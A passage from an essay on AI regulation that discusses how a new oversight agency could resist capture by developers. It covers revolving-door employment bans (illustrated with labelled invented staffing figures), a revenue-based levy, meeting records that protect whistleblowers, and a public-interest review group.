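Capture is harder to prevent when the stakes are high, because people who fear a catastrophe may accept a rule without asking who benefits from it, and officials may have good security reasons to hide the evidence behind it. A public-interest group with access to that evidence could help, as could regular reviews. But most of these safeguards protect an agency after it exists, and by then companies may already have shaped the law that created it.

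Safeguards against capture do not guarantee that a rule works. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study companies that build general models and others that adapt them. It finds that badly designed minimum requirements can lower overall safety, because the builders rely on the safety work that the law demands from the adapters. An honest, well-staffed agency could make that mistake without any lobbying.

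Metcalf's argument is a good reason to add safeguards and check the rules carefully, but a weaker reason to have no rules, because powerful companies can also use their influence to prevent regulation.

### An agency with 100 staff

Suppose a new agency has 100 staff to oversee five developers. Sixty are technical, or 12 for each developer, and they stay for four years on average. The agency must then recruit 15 a year to keep those posts filled. The figures below are invented, but they show how an employment ban could leave posts empty:

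| Rule for departing technical staff | Recruits a year | Average stay | Posts filled, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 15 | 4 years | 60 |
| Two-year ban on joining any of the five developers | 9 | 4 years | 36 |
| Same ban, but staff stay longer | 9 | 5 years | 45 |
| Two-year ban on joining a developer they have checked | 13 | 4 years | 52 |

The broad revolving-door ban could leave only about seven testers for each developer. They would have to rely more on the developers' explanations, which would make information capture easier. The narrower ban loses fewer posts and would still remove much of the temptation if testers resemble the patent examiners, who favoured their eventual employers more than other local firms. But it conflicts with rotating inspectors, because a tester who inspected a different developer each year would be banned from working for four of the five after four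 years.

Charging developers in proportion to their revenue is fairer than splitting the levy equally, which would burden the smallest developer most. But if one developer earned half of the five companies' combined revenue, it would supply half the agency's budget. The law should therefore fix the levy's total and make the other developers cover any shortfall, so that a fall in the biggest payer's revenue doesn't reduce the agency's budget.

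Publishing a record of every meeting could expose whistleblowers, because a developer might recognise its own employee in it. The agency could leave meetings with whistleblowers out of the public version and let the public-interest group inspect the full record. The group's members would then need security clearance and limits on which jobs they could take afterwards, so fewer people would be willing to serve.

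If each developer releases four models a year, the group would have 20 reviews to follow. Like the Australian federation, it could read the papers for all of them and attend only the disputed ones, to avoid delaying every release.

If the agency can't afford all these safeguards, it should probably fill the technical posts first. Colleagues can recheck the work of a tester who has a conflict of interest, but without enough staff the agency can't run the tests at all.
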